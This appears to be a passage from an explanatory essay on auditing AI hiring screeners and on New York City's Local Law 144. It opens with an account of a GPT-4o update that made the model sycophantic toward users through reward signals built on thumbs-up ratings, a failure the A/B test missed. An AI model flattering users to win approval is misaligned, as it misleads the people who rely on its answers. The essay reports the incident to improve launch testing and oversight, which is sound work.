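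OpenAI had trained the model partly by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

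Before launch, the standard evaluations generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of users on the old version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its launch process included no test for sycophancy. It chose to trust the users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call".

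The A/B test was a poor check on this failure because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which the company had also used in training. A model that had learned to please people would tend to do well on it. Recruiters' mistakes cause a similar problem when they appear in both training and test data.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days of bad behaviour could affect many people.

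OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch. Previously, it had used tests of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests looked good, and planned to let some volunteers try certain models earlier. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

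The company's own account is unusually frank about the decision, but it doesn't specify who can block a launch or how strong a tester's doubt must be.

A company can deal with such doubts by testing them. Suppose someone had written 200 questions in which the user states a mistaken opinion, and the old model had endorsed the mistake 20 times and the new one 50 times (these numbers are invented). Chance would almost never produce such a large difference. For the screener, any tester could have the right to delay the launch for two days while a colleague designs a similar test.

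### Which changes require a new audit

OpenAI concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. Raji and colleagues cite an older software engineering principle, "Change Anything Change Everything", that because a model mixes its data sources, nobody can change one part and be sure the rest will behave as before.

Repeating the whole audit after every change would be impractical, so the company should decide in advance which parts each change affects:

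| Change to the screener | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retraining, or a new version of the supplier's language model | Every test of the final product |
| A new threshold | Error rates, group comparisons and hidden-text tests |
| A new job, client or country | The whole audit, starting with its purpose |
| A new file converter | Misread files, hidden text and a short silent run |
| Summaries switched back on | Tests for invented qualifications and leaked data |
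| Less reading by recruiters | The pilot |

The supplier may change its model without telling anyone, so the contract should require notice. The company can also rerun a fixed set of CVs every week and investigate any change in the scores.

Applicants can change even if the software doesn't. If about 670 warehouse CVs arrive each week and the screener normally flags 11.6%, the weekly share has a standard deviation of

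$$\sqrt{\frac{0.116 \times 0.884}{670}} \approx 1.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

The company could investigate whenever the share falls outside three standard deviations, or about 7.9% to 15.3%. This rule would cause a false alarm less than once every five years. But a stable share doesn't prove the screener is still choosing the right people, so a yearly audit is a sensible minimum.

### What the report must contain

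SMACTR's summary report and design history file are a good starting point. To repeat the screener's audit, an outsider would need:

- the exact versions of the screener and the supplier's model, with the threshold, settings and instructions;
- the limits, with proof of the date on which the company fixed them;
- the source and dates of the test data, the jobs they cover, and how the auditor can obtain them;
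- the test files or code, the number of runs, and the rules by which judges counted a failure;
- the counts behind every percentage, including people whose group is unknown;
- failed results as well as retests, each with its fix and owner;
- everything that nobody tested, and any redactions;
- the decision, the residual risk, and the names of those who approved or opposed the launch.

The applications and working attacks are too sensitive to publish. An outside auditor could see them under a confidentiality agreement, while readers of the public version would learn only that they exist.

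The number of people whose group is unknown can greatly affect how certain an impact ratio is. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 425 of 1,000 from group B, for an impact ratio of 0.85. Another 300 applicants didn't state their group, and the tool selects 140 of them. If those 140 all belong to group A and the 160 rejected applicants all belong to group B, the ratio falls to 0.65. The true ratio is probably much less extreme, but a reader who sees only "0.85" can't tell how uncertain it is.

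In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined 116 published audits of hiring tools and found that many could have fallen below the four-fifths threshold, depending on the missing demographic information. Some reports omitted the type of data or its collection date. Companies often posted new audits at the same web address as old ones, erasing the earlier results, and one report disappeared before the researchers could check their copy of its data. An audit report therefore needs a date, a permanent web address and machine-readable tables.

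### What New York City's Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Local Law 144 required the 116 audits. Since July 2023, it has prohibited employers from using certain automated hiring or promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

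The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the ratio compares the shares of each group that score above the median. An employer may use the scores very differently. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and 500 in each group score above the median, so the reported ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 232 applicants, 150 from one group and 82 from the other, the ratio for interviews is 0.55.

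Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply.

The law also covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

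### How many employers published audits

In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, some may have decided that theirs was outside the law's scope, and some may have sent notices by email. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers who comply but can't identify those who don't. Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. According to an industry report, over 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, but not all such software would fall under the law.

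Employers also have reasons to avoid publishing. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a poor result could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the reports Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8. Most of the tools may have met the four-fifths rule, but employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

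### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was poorly prepared to enforce the law. Its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council in June 2025 that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about such tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. The department received only two complaints from July 2023 to June 2025, the period the Comptroller examined, according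 to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). Because so many test calls failed to reach the department, the small number of complaints is a poor measure of how many employers broke the law.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including some involving the auditor's independence and the data. Outside researchers had already found these companies, so they should have been among the easiest to check. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

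The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another, promising better handling of complaints and more technical help. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to look for violations beyond those in complaints, or to fully investigate the ones the Comptroller had identified. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that it did.

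WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money and staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions are among his early priorities. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In May, a council member proposed a separate AI office within the department to handle complaints. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

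More staff could lead more employers to publish audits, but the law still doesn't require anyone to act on a bad result. As Kun describes it, the law only penalizes withholding the information, so any penalty for what the audits reveal has to come from other laws. Dunham reports that in a case against Workday, a large vendor of hiring software, a federal judge has ruled that the company can be treated as an employer under anti-discrimination law.

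### Whether an audit can legitimise the wrong system

An audit can also make matters worse if people take a pass as proof that a system should exist. Ragnedda and Ruiu call this "bias laundering". An audit that checks only the technical target makes the political choice behind it look authoritative, even if nobody acts in bad faith. For example, a welfare model could flag every group at the same rate and still serve a policy that punishes poor people.

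They want audits to establish who chose the target, who controls the system, who gains from it, who bears its errors, and who can contest a decision. For the screener, the auditor would check whether the client could keep its applicants' records if it stopped using the system. The auditor would also count the time that wrongly rejected people spend on appeals among the burdens the screener creates.

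Defenders of audits can reply that a good audit examines a system's purpose first, as SMACTR's reviewers do during scoping. Those reviewers could reject the hypothetical child-abuse tool because using it would be unethical, however well its makers measured its errors.

The reply works only if the reviewers' objections have consequences. Amsterdam's Participation Council called for an end to Smart Check more than a year before the pilot, and the city went ahead. Local Law 144 doesn't require an auditor to consider a tool's purpose. Whoever has the authority to refuse the launch should therefore also be able to stop the project at the scoping stage, when the company has spent little and can stop more easily.

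The client also needs to reconsider the screener's purpose after the tests, because restrictions can remove much of the benefit. If a recruiter needs three minutes per CV, reading all 50,000 takes 2,500 hours a year, the work of about one and a half full-time recruiters. A screener limited to the 35,000 warehouse CVs could save at most 1,750 hours, or roughly one recruiter's work. The client would have to decide whether that saving is worth wrongly rejecting about 105 suitable people a year. To make that comparison properly, it first needs to measure how many suitable people its own recruiters reject.
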